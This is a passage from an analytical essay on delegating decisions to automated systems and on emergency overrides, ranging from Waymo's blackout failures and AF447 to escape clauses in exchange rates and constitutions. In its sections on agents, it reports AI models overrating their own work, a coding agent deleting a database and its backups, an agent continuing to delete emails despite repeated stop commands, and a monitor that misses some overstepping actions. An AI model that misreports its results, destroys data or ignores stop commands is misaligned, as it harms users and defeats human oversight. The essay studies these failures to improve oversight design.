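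Not every recent model is overconfident. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to score programs they had just written, then compared those scores with the results of hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, giving several programs scores in the mid-90s when their true scores were below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. These experiments were preliminary and did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which the researchers tested only on keeping time.

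Smaller models, which companies may prefer because they are cheap to run, can overestimate their success much more. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success on command-line tasks by 13 to 15 points, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so by 38 to 41. A principal therefore has to measure the overconfidence of the particular model, on the kind of work it will do, and measure it again when the supplier replaces the model.

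### Why unfamiliar cases are harder to flag

A novel situation can cause more errors and make each one less likely to be flagged. Suppose a system errs on 1 per cent of familiar cases and flags 80 per cent of those errors for review. In 1,000 cases, it makes 10 errors and leaves 2 unflagged. If it errs on 20 per cent of unfamiliar cases and flags only 30 per cent of those errors, it makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases and leaves 140 unflagged. That is 20 times as many errors and 70 times as many unflagged ones.

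The warning can weaken because a system's confidence measures how clearly a case falls on one side of a boundary it has learned, not how closely the case resembles those it learned from. Suppose a lender's model has learned from applicants with incomes between £20,000 and £80,000, and its confidence that an applicant will repay is 50 per cent at £40,000 and 88 per cent at £60,000. If the same curve continues, its confidence keeps rising beyond the range of its data and exceeds 99.9999 per cent at £200,000, although it learned from no applicants with incomes that high.

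Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network has the same problem. Its confidence eventually becomes very high as inputs move away from the training data in almost any direction. This result concerns extreme inputs, so a moderately unusual case may still make a network less confident.

Designers can add a detector for inputs that differ from the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs. Many detectors use the original classifier's confidence or internal measurements. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that this can't work reliably, because a classifier learns what separates the known categories from one another. A program that tells cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the picture contains a feature the program uses to distinguish dogs from cats.

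Correcting the confidence figures in advance does not solve this. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested several methods on data progressively less like the training data. Accuracy and calibration both got worse, and a correction fitted to familiar data was no longer adequate. Combining several separately trained networks held up better. Kaddour and colleagues' statistical correction might therefore work well on next month's ordinary software tasks but fail when the kind of task changes.

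Difficulty alone seems to weaken the warning less. When Suvarna and colleagues moved from an easier set of tasks to a harder one, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell by about 20 points and its predicted success by about 17. The predictions reflected most of the added difficulty, but they had been so overconfident on the easier set that they were still far too high on the harder one. Both sets contained the same general kind of task, so the result doesn't show how the predictions would change on an unfamiliar kind.

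### The broken leg

People may be able to recognise an exception that a system's data doesn't cover. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer learns that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, which can't allow for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data.

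Meehl did not conclude that experts should overrule formulas freely. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reported that clinicians who could overrule a statistical prediction saw too many exceptions and made more wrong changes than right ones.

A few unnecessary exceptions can cancel the benefit of the real ones. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right in 80 per cent of ordinary cases. In 1,000 cases, a clinician finds ten real broken-leg cases and corrects the prediction each time. The clinician also reverses the prediction in 50 ordinary cases that merely look unusual. If those 50 are typical, these reversals correct 10 predictions and spoil 40. The clinician has then corrected 20 predictions in total and spoiled 40, so following the formula every time would have been better.

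A broken leg is also an unusually easy exception, since anyone can see it and its effect on a trip to the cinema is obvious. In a financial crisis, experts may agree that something unusual has happened but disagree about whether it calls for higher or lower interest rates.

### Large and small overrides

Sales forecasting provides evidence on when discretion helps. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where planners could change the computer's forecasts. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy more than small ones, which often made the forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests the planners were too optimistic.

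The likely explanation is that planners made large changes when they knew something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when they merely felt that a figure looked wrong. If so, a modest cost for each override could improve the forecasts by discouraging small changes. This lends some support to Lohmann's costly override, but a large adjustment doesn't necessarily mean a large shock, because a planner can make a large change for a bad reason.

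In later field studies, most overrides did harm, with important exceptions. In an experiment at a car-parts retailer, published in 2020, Kesavan and Kushwaha found that merchants who overrode a computer's stocking decisions reduced profits by about 6 per cent overall. However, their overrides increased profits on products whose sales were still growing. Those products have a short sales history, which fits the idea that people add most where the computer has little data to learn from.

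The answer also depends on who is judging. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they overruled it, 90 per cent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent outperformed it.

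People can also catch a faulty system. A technical fault once caused Allegheny County's algorithm to miscalculate some scores for child-maltreatment reports. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had information about each family that a supervisor who saw only the score would have lacked.

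These studies concern decisions people make every week. They provide little evidence of how well people recognise an event that happens once in a career, when they have had no chance to learn from earlier mistakes.

### Consequences for referral, triggers and discretion

Self-referral is useful for deciding which cases a limited number of reviewers should see first, because that requires only a ranking. The principal has to use past results to estimate how far down the list reviewers need to go, and should distrust that estimate when the work changes. Self-referral is therefore better suited to hard cases in ordinary conditions than to an unprecedented shock.

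An external trigger can use the principal's own figures for harm and accuracy, which systems get wrong. The principal can estimate the harm from each type of action and set limits accordingly, so the system does not have to notice the stakes. To measure accuracy, the principal can have people check a random sample of the cases that the system handled alone. Suppose they check 50 cases a day and raise an alarm if they find at least three errors. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, they will raise a false alarm on about 1.4 per cent of days. If its accuracy falls to 90 per cent, they will raise the alarm on about 89 per cent of days, however confident the system remains. Daily checks work only if the reviewers can recognise errors and the damage builds up slowly enough for the checks to limit it.

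The evidence supports letting people override a system when they can name a relevant fact that it lacks. A general feeling that a case is unusual is a much weaker reason. The principal should also record how each person's overrides turn out, since a minority of the judges added a great deal and the rest mostly did harm. Counting apparent successes can make poor overrides look good, because it is often impossible to observe what would have happened without the override. For example, when a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, no one finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

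## Can people take over in time?

Recognising an emergency helps only if someone can then act in time. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many of the cars in a driverless fleet requested help from a person, as their designers intended, but the answers came too slowly.

The cars belonged to Waymo, a self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. A car that can't determine how to proceed contacts remote staff. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, these staff send the car advice rather than steering it. The car normally then carries on. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, though, a car would first request confirmation and wait for the answer.

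Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a company post from three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation created a backlog and added to the congestion.

### The evening of the blackout

The timeline below combines four accounts. Waymo (2026) gave its version in a filing to state regulators, and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's. Smart Cities Dive reported the electricity company's times, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes the mayor's text messages.

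| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | A major outage begins. It peaks about two hours later, affecting about 130,000 customers. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation that caused the outage and have to move a Waymo car out of the way. |
| 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level. |
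| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes. |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6–8 pm | Reports of stopped cars reach their peak. |
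| 8:24 pm | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations he reported are clear. |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark signals. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. The SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. It also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, probably because it mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

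The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A Waymo representative told regulators in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The fire department's records list three such cases.

Emergency dispatchers could try to get a car moved by calling Waymo's hotline for first responders. They called 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo later explained that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its answers to the hotline. The same shock had therefore slowed both the cars' requests for help and the city's attempts to step in.

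### Competing explanations

Waymo blames the number of requests, but CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the mobile network failed and cut the cars off from their base. It quotes Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, who argues that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and that less human involvement would be safer. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, takes the opposite view in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. She sees remote staff as the protection when the system fails and wants the government to require backup capacity.

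Lost connections may explain some of the stops, but they are unlikely to be the main cause if Waymo's figures are right, because the requests were reaching its staff and nearly all the cars later drove on.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raises another possibility, that Waymo had poor methods for sorting and assigning requests. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. A rough calculation makes this plausible. CBS News reports that Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for its whole fleet. Two-minute checks for all 7,000 crossings, spread evenly over six hours, would have occupied 39 people. The total work was therefore not obviously too much for 70, even allowing for other cities. The requests must have bunched together, taken longer than two minutes, or reached staff in an unhelpful order.

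Waymo didn't explain in its filing why requests surged at 5 pm, about two hours after the outage peaked. The sun had just set, which may have made dark junctions harder for the cars to interpret, but this is only a guess.

### What changed afterwards

According to Waymo's filing, an alert now warns the company when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and the company can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also described a new system for prioritizing problems. It declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

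New state rules followed in April. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials declare an emergency zone, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The rules also set standards for remote staff. The emergency provisions start on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

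Three days later, traffic after the Independence Day fireworks stranded dozens of Waymo cars in the Presidio, a large park in the city. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In a letter to the state's transport secretary, quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor then cited reports that manual overrides had not worked as designed and argued that state rules still didn't adequately cover major incidents.

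Another regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, licenses robotaxis to carry passengers. Its staff asked Waymo in May how it protects riders during disruptions, and approved the company's expansion in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the objection as outside the scope of the review, because the DMV is responsible for road safety. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September, has no section on the blackout or emergency planning. Neither document was meant to establish why the cars stopped.

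The DMV has since taken authority back from Waymo, but for a different reason. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the DMV issued the order in November after incidents in construction zones.

### When every agent asks at once

Any arrangement in which many agents refer difficult cases to a few people can fail as Waymo's did. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes two minutes to answer. That is 2,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about 33 people constantly busy. If the cars send their requests at unrelated times, a staff of 50 will nearly always have someone free. After months of prompt answers, 50 people will seem to be enough.

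A blackout gives all 1,000 cars the same problem at the same time. If each car now sends twelve requests an hour, answering them promptly takes 400 people. A staff of 50 can answer only 25 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every 40 minutes. If a car drives for three minutes between requests, it stands still for the other 37.

| Staff | Time a car stands still for each request | Cars standing still at any moment |
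|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 minutes | 925 |
| 100 | 17 minutes | 850 |
| 200 | 7 minutes | 700 |
| 400 | 2 minutes | 400 |

Doubling the staff from 50 to 100 gets only 75 more cars moving. Even with 400 people, two cars in five are waiting at any moment, because each answer still takes two minutes. Real delays would probably be worse, since stopped cars block others and lead to more requests for help.

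The same surge can happen in systems other than cars. An insurer whose software refers unusual claims to staff, for example, would face one after a flood. Good service on ordinary days is weak evidence of how well the system would work on such a day, because ordinary requests are mostly independent of one another.

### How long a driver needs

In a car that drives itself only part of the time, the person who takes over is already in the driver's seat. The car doesn't have to wait for someone to become available, but the driver still has to look up, understand the situation and act. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The average takeover took 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or looking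 at something else. They were faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

Some people respond much more slowly than these averages. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when asked to do so in non-urgent conditions. Drivers may also need more time to drive well after they take the wheel. In *Transition to Manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014), drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

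UN Regulation 157 sets rules for cars that can keep to their lane on a motorway without the driver's constant attention. When such a car reaches the limits of what it can handle, it must proceed as follows:

1. The system asks the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime.
2. If the driver doesn't respond, the warning becomes stronger after four seconds at most.
3. If there is still no response, the car begins to slow to a stop with its hazard lights on. It normally can't start this manoeuvre until at least ten seconds after the first request, though a severe fault allows it to start at once.
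4. If a collision is imminent at any point, the car brakes or swerves without waiting for the driver.

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time, but too short for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. The regulation is sound mainly because it requires the car to be able to stop safely by itself if the driver doesn't respond.

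### Taking over in an unfamiliar state

The crew of Air France flight 447 had to take over without warning. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected at once. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

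One of the two co-pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recovered control. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

The French accident investigators' final report (2012) suggests that lack of time was not the main problem. The airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute, and the aircraft was still flyable when the autopilot disconnected. Other crews had kept control after the same fault. But neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, and the crew did not recognise the stall.

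The instruments made this harder. When the measured speed became very low, the computer rejected it as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measured speed became valid again and the warning resumed. When a machine gives up control because its sensors have failed, its displays may misrepresent the situation. The person taking over then has to work out what is wrong as well as what to do, and an average takeover time from a driving simulator is a poor estimate of how long that will take.

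### Losing the skill to step in

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why such handovers are so difficult. Automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled, but they must still step in when something unusual happens, which is when they need to be more skilled than average. Operators get less practice as the system becomes more reliable, so Bainbridge argued that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

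Later evidence supports her, although some skills fade more than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with the mental skills that the crew of flight 447 needed most, such as keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising failed instruments.

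Skill may also fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

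### Approving an AI agent's work

Some AI agents ask for permission before each significant action, which may spare people from having to take over suddenly. People who receive many such requests may stop reading them carefully, which is known as approval fatigue. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93 per cent of permission requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests may be harmless, but it does mean that they see few requests worth refusing.

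Many users stop approving individual steps as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. Watching the agent and stepping in when necessary may be a better use of attention than approving every step, but only if the user notices the problem in time to stop it.

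People can't always take over in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. One kind is "no timely intervention", where people can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. Another kind is "intervention or handoff failure", where someone tries to stop the system and can't. In one of these cases, an agent that had begun deleting a user's emails carried on despite repeated commands to stop.

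These two failures need different remedies. A compulsory delay before deletion might have saved the database, but a faster stop button wouldn't have. The owner of the emails needed a way to cut off the agent's access without relying on the agent to obey. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found all 12 kinds of failure both where people took part in every step and where the agent worked largely alone, so involving people at every step doesn't entirely prevent any of them. Their incidents come from public reports, which can't show how common each kind is.

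Approval can be more useful when an agent asks for it less often. If the agent makes 100 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to check properly, the user needs 50 minutes. If it asks only about the ten actions that nobody could undo, the user needs five minutes and is more likely to check each one properly.

### Fallback states

People have more time to take over when a system has a good fallback state, a condition it can safely enter without a human decision. For a driverless car, this often means stopping. Smith argues that not every stop should count as safe and that there should be a minimum standard. In his view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't may not deserve to be classified as able to manage without a driver.

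Designers also have to consider every car using the fallback at once. One car parked at the roadside does little harm, but several hundred could obstruct an evacuation. During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and then returned them to its depots in waves, which is better than leaving them at junctions. A stationary car can't wait indefinitely, as the cars that ran out of power on 4 July show.

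Stopping can be dangerous for software too. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it in worse condition than if it had finished. Its designers need to provide points where it can pause safely, and the agent should ask its questions at those points.

### Reserves, drills and decisions for a whole fleet

Cummings and Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, want robotaxi companies to meet extra requirements as their fleets grow. San Francisco's transport agency asks for emergency plans that scale with the fleet, and for joint exercises in which companies and public agencies test them. People in driving simulators take over faster after practice, but there is little direct evidence that drills would speed up a company's response to a disaster.

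A drill could at least have revealed the problem with the hotline, though a real event had already done so six months before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to Waymo, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The company acted only after the mayor sent a text.

Keeping enough permanent staff for the worst day would be expensive. In the example with 1,000 cars, the company would need to pay 400 people when 33 could do the ordinary work. It could train other employees to help in an emergency, but they would need regular practice to avoid the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

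One decision for the whole fleet can achieve more than answering cars one at a time. If marking an area as blacked out removes nine requests in ten, the 1,000 cars send 1,200 requests an hour instead of 12,000, and 40 people can answer them. Waymo has adopted this approach. It works when many cars need the same instruction, such as how to treat a dark traffic signal, but not when each junction has a different obstruction. A mistake also affects every car in the area, so staff should check such a decision more carefully than an answer to one car.

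### Asking a stronger system first

An agent can also refer difficult work to a more capable AI system before involving a person. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh et al., 2026) tested this on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. A small model started each task, and a program compared the model's internal activity with records of its past successes and failures. When the activity looked more like the failures, the program gave the task to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.

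With the best of the small models, the combination completed 73.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 72.9 per cent for Opus 5 alone, and cost 19 per cent less. Handing over tasks at random for the same cost lowered the success rate by about 9 percentage points. An advantage of the method is that it doesn't use the small model's stated confidence, since models' stated confidence is often too high. However, the new task must resemble earlier ones closely enough for the comparison to be informative, and the researchers did not test the method on an unprecedented shock.

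A second system can also replace some requests for human approval. Anthropic's auto mode uses one model to check the actions of another and block those that appear to exceed the user's instructions. In the company's own test on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, the checker missed 17 per cent. That may still be better than a tired person who approves nearly everything. A principal can have such a checker review routine requests instead of a person, as long as it doesn't miss the same problems as the model it checks.

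## Will the power be used only in emergencies, and given back?

Real principals have their own interests, although most models of delegation assume that the agent is biased and the principal wants only the right action. A government may gain from declaring an emergency, and it may prefer to keep the extra authority afterwards. The people it governs also change their behavior based on what they expect it to do, which can cause the emergency.

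### When expecting an exception brings it about

Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studied a government that has fixed its exchange rate but can devalue the currency if it accepts a political cost. As in Lohmann's model, workers agree wages before the shock arrives, so if they expect a devaluation, which would raise prices, they ask for more pay. Should the government then keep the rate fixed, labour is too expensive and unemployment rises. The pressure on the government, in per cent, is

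expected depreciation + k + shock

k is the unexpected fall in the currency that would raise employment to the government's target in an ordinary year. A positive shock lowers employment. The government devalues when the pressure passes a level that depends on how much political damage devaluing would do.

In one of Obstfeld's examples, k is 1.5, shocks range from −3 to 3, and the government devalues once the pressure reaches about 3.34. The devaluation offsets three quarters of the pressure. This economy has three possible equilibria.

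1. People expect the currency to lose 0.39 per cent on average. The pressure reaches 3.34 only if the shock is above 1.45, which happens 13 per cent of the time. Devaluations average about 2.9 per cent when they occur, or 0.39 per cent over all periods, so people were right.
2. People expect a loss of 4.4 per cent. The pressure now reaches 3.34 unless the shock is below −2.56, meaning unusually good news. The government devalues 99 per cent of the time, by about 4.4 per cent, and people were right again.
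3. People expect about 3 per cent. This is a tipping point. If they expect slightly more, the government devalues often enough to push expectations up towards 4.4 per cent. If they expect slightly less, expectations fall back towards 0.39.

The shocks, the political cost and the government's preferences are the same in all three cases. Obstfeld measures the loss by asking how much more the shocks would have to vary, under ideal policy, to do as much damage.

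| | Chance of devaluation | Expected depreciation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause, low expectations | 13% | 0.39% | 87% |
| Clause, middle case | 83% | 3.0% | 240% |
| Clause, high expectations | 99% | 4.4% | 329% |
| Rate fixed for good | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The clause is slightly better than a permanently fixed rate in the best case but far worse in the worst case. Measured by the government's underlying loss, the permanently fixed rate is preferable if the chance of the worst case is more than about 3.5 per cent.

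The clause is safer when the government has less to gain from surprising people. With k at half this level and devaluations that offset only half of the pressure, Obstfeld finds a single outcome, which is better than both a fixed rate and complete freedom. But he estimates that a government willing to accept three years of 2 per cent extra unemployment to cut inflation permanently by one point would still offset about 73 per cent of the pressure. The clause may therefore be risky even for governments that dislike inflation.

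This complicates Lohmann's case for a costly override, because setting the right cost does not guarantee the right result. A country can also suffer without ever using its escape clause, because wages stay too high as long as people expect a devaluation. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy, which was forced out of Europe's system of linked exchange rates the following year. In a later paper, he argued that earlier theories did little to explain the system's collapse in 1992–93 because they ignored how governments respond to markets. But it is hard to show that expectations caused the collapse, because high German interest rates were straining the system anyway.

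One remedy is to make the penalty for using the clause so high that nobody expects the government to use it, but this also gives up the clause's benefits. Another is to tie the exception to the shock itself. The threshold then doesn't change when expectations do, as long as expectations can't affect what the trigger measures.

### A promise the principal can always break

Inside a firm, the boss can usually reverse a subordinate's decision, whatever the boss has promised. In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), Baker, Gibbons and Murphy therefore treat delegation as only a promise not to interfere. The boss keeps that promise for the sake of future benefits, such as a subordinate who continues to look for good projects.

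Suppose keeping its promise earns headquarters 2 a year more than deciding everything itself would. If headquarters discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, the promise is worth 20. Headquarters will accept a decision that costs it 15, but it will reverse one that costs 30, even if the subordinate never trusts it again. The promise is therefore weakest in extreme cases. A crisis can weaken it further by making the future less certain. If headquarters doubts that the firm will survive and discounts the future at 25 per cent, the promise is worth only 8.

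The loss of trust works like the political penalty in Lohmann's model, but no one has to write it into law. The two sides could also agree beforehand to exempt extreme cases, so that a reversal in a real crisis breaks no promise. That works only if the subordinate can see that the case is extreme, because otherwise headquarters can call any costly decision a crisis.

Baker and colleagues also compare bosses who know what a project will bring them with bosses who don't. An uninformed boss is less tempted to break a promise not to interfere, because they can't tell which projects are worth vetoing. Checking the agent's claims can therefore make informal delegation harder to sustain, even though those checks are what make an escape clause work.

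### Reluctance to let go of a decision

A principal may also want control for its own sake. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested this with students in Zurich. In each of ten rounds, a principal and an agent faced 36 cards, 35 of them face down. One hidden card was best for the principal and another was best for the agent. Each player could pay for a chance to learn what all the cards were. Whoever held the decision right then heard the other's recommendation and chose a card.

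The principal first decided whether to keep that right or hand it over. In two versions of the game, the agent's favourite card paid the principal 35 points, against 40 for the principal's own favourite. Handing the right over cost little and made the agent search harder, so a principal who cared only about money would always have done so. Principals handed it over in 35.5 per cent of rounds in one version and 42.7 per cent in the other. Those who did earned 30 and 45 per cent more, respectively, than those who kept it.

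Pessimism about the agents does not explain this. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how hard they expected agents to search. Given those expectations, 68 per cent of the decisions to keep control in one version, and 92 per cent in the other, lowered the principal's expected earnings. Inexperience was not the main reason either. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for delegating, principals still delegated only 56.5 per cent of the time in the second half.

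Part of the explanation seems to be that people dislike being overruled. Some principals delegated, learned which card was best for them, and then saw the agent choose a different one. They were roughly 13 to 22 percentage points less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had learned nothing, although the agent's choice had paid both groups the same. FORRT's *The Lure of Authority*, an entry in a database of replications, reports a successful replication by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

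Another experiment measured how much people value control. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) asked principals for the lowest effort from an agent at which they would delegate a decision. At that level, keeping the decision and delegating it should be equally attractive. The principals later valued two lotteries with the same odds and payoffs as those two options, but with no decision to give up. They valued the lottery that matched delegation 16.7 per cent more highly, so they had been demanding that much extra to give up control. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in Cologne and found a difference of 17.0 per cent.

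Buffat and colleagues also tested pairs of people who had to agree on each decision. Their average was almost the same, at 17.6 per cent, but the 21 pairs that worked together smoothly demanded 8.6 per cent, while the nine in which someone felt excluded or gave up demanded 38.7 per cent. The version published in 2023, *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, describes this analysis as exploratory, and nine pairs is a small sample. If the result holds more widely, a divided cabinet would be a poor judge of when to give a decision back.

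These players were students deciding over small sums, and none of them had to return power borrowed for an emergency. But the experiments show that people keep control of decisions at a cost to themselves, even when they have no career or policy to protect.

### Emergency constitutions

About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, which set out who may declare an emergency and which powers the government then gains. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared these provisions across countries to see whether the extra powers help governments cope with natural disasters. In disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. Where an emergency was easier to declare, disasters also did more harm to basic human rights.

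Bjørnskov and Voigt hadn't expected the higher death tolls, and think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Comparisons between countries can't rule out other causes. For example, states that are bad at organising relief may also tend to concentrate power in the executive. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the view that stronger emergency powers generally save lives.

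The same researchers reached a similar conclusion about terrorism, using data on 79 countries from 1970 to 2014. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency after more attacks, and less likely in election years. Repression rose substantially after a declaration, and countries already under an emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks.

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2021) found that across 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016, democratic decline was 75 per cent more likely under a state of emergency. Here too the cause could run both ways, because a democracy already in trouble has more emergencies to declare.

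### Europe's fiscal escape clauses

The European Union's fiscal rules, which limit government deficits and debt, have long included a general escape clause for a severe downturn in the euro area or the EU as a whole. The European Commission proposed using it for the first time on 20 March 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, which few people disputed was an emergency. Finance ministers agreed three days later.

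Ending the clause was harder. It had no expiry date and no test for when to stop. In March 2021 the Commission proposed a test, based mainly on whether output had returned to its level at the end of 2019, and expected the clause to end after 2022. EU output passed that level during 2021, but in May 2022 the Commission extended the clause through 2023, citing the war in Ukraine and high energy prices. These were real shocks, but not the one that had justified the exception.

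The clause did end on schedule after that, though about a year later than the Commission's own test had implied. In July 2024 the EU opened disciplinary procedures against seven countries with excessive deficits, so governments had not escaped the limits permanently.

New rules in 2024 limited the general clause to one year, though the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, can extend it by up to a year at a time. The rules also created a national clause for a single country facing exceptional circumstances outside its control. The country applies, the Commission assesses the request and makes a recommendation, and the Council decides.

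In March 2025 the Commission invited all members to apply together to use this national clause for extra defence spending of up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2028. The Council approved 15 countries in July 2025, including Poland, Finland, Greece and Portugal, and added Germany in October. France, Italy and Spain did not apply that year, so governments do not automatically take a looser limit when offered one.

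The limits on amount, purpose and time are an improvement on 2020, but the need may not be temporary. Governments plan higher defence spending well beyond 2028, and the Commission expects them to pay for it then by cutting other spending or raising revenue. A country that used the full allowance every year would have added about 6 per cent of GDP to its debt by that point, before interest and growth. It would have to find 1.5 per cent of GDP in its budget quite quickly or ask for an extension. It's too early to know which governments will choose, but an exception for a lasting need encourages them to ask for more time.

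### Do the safeguards work?

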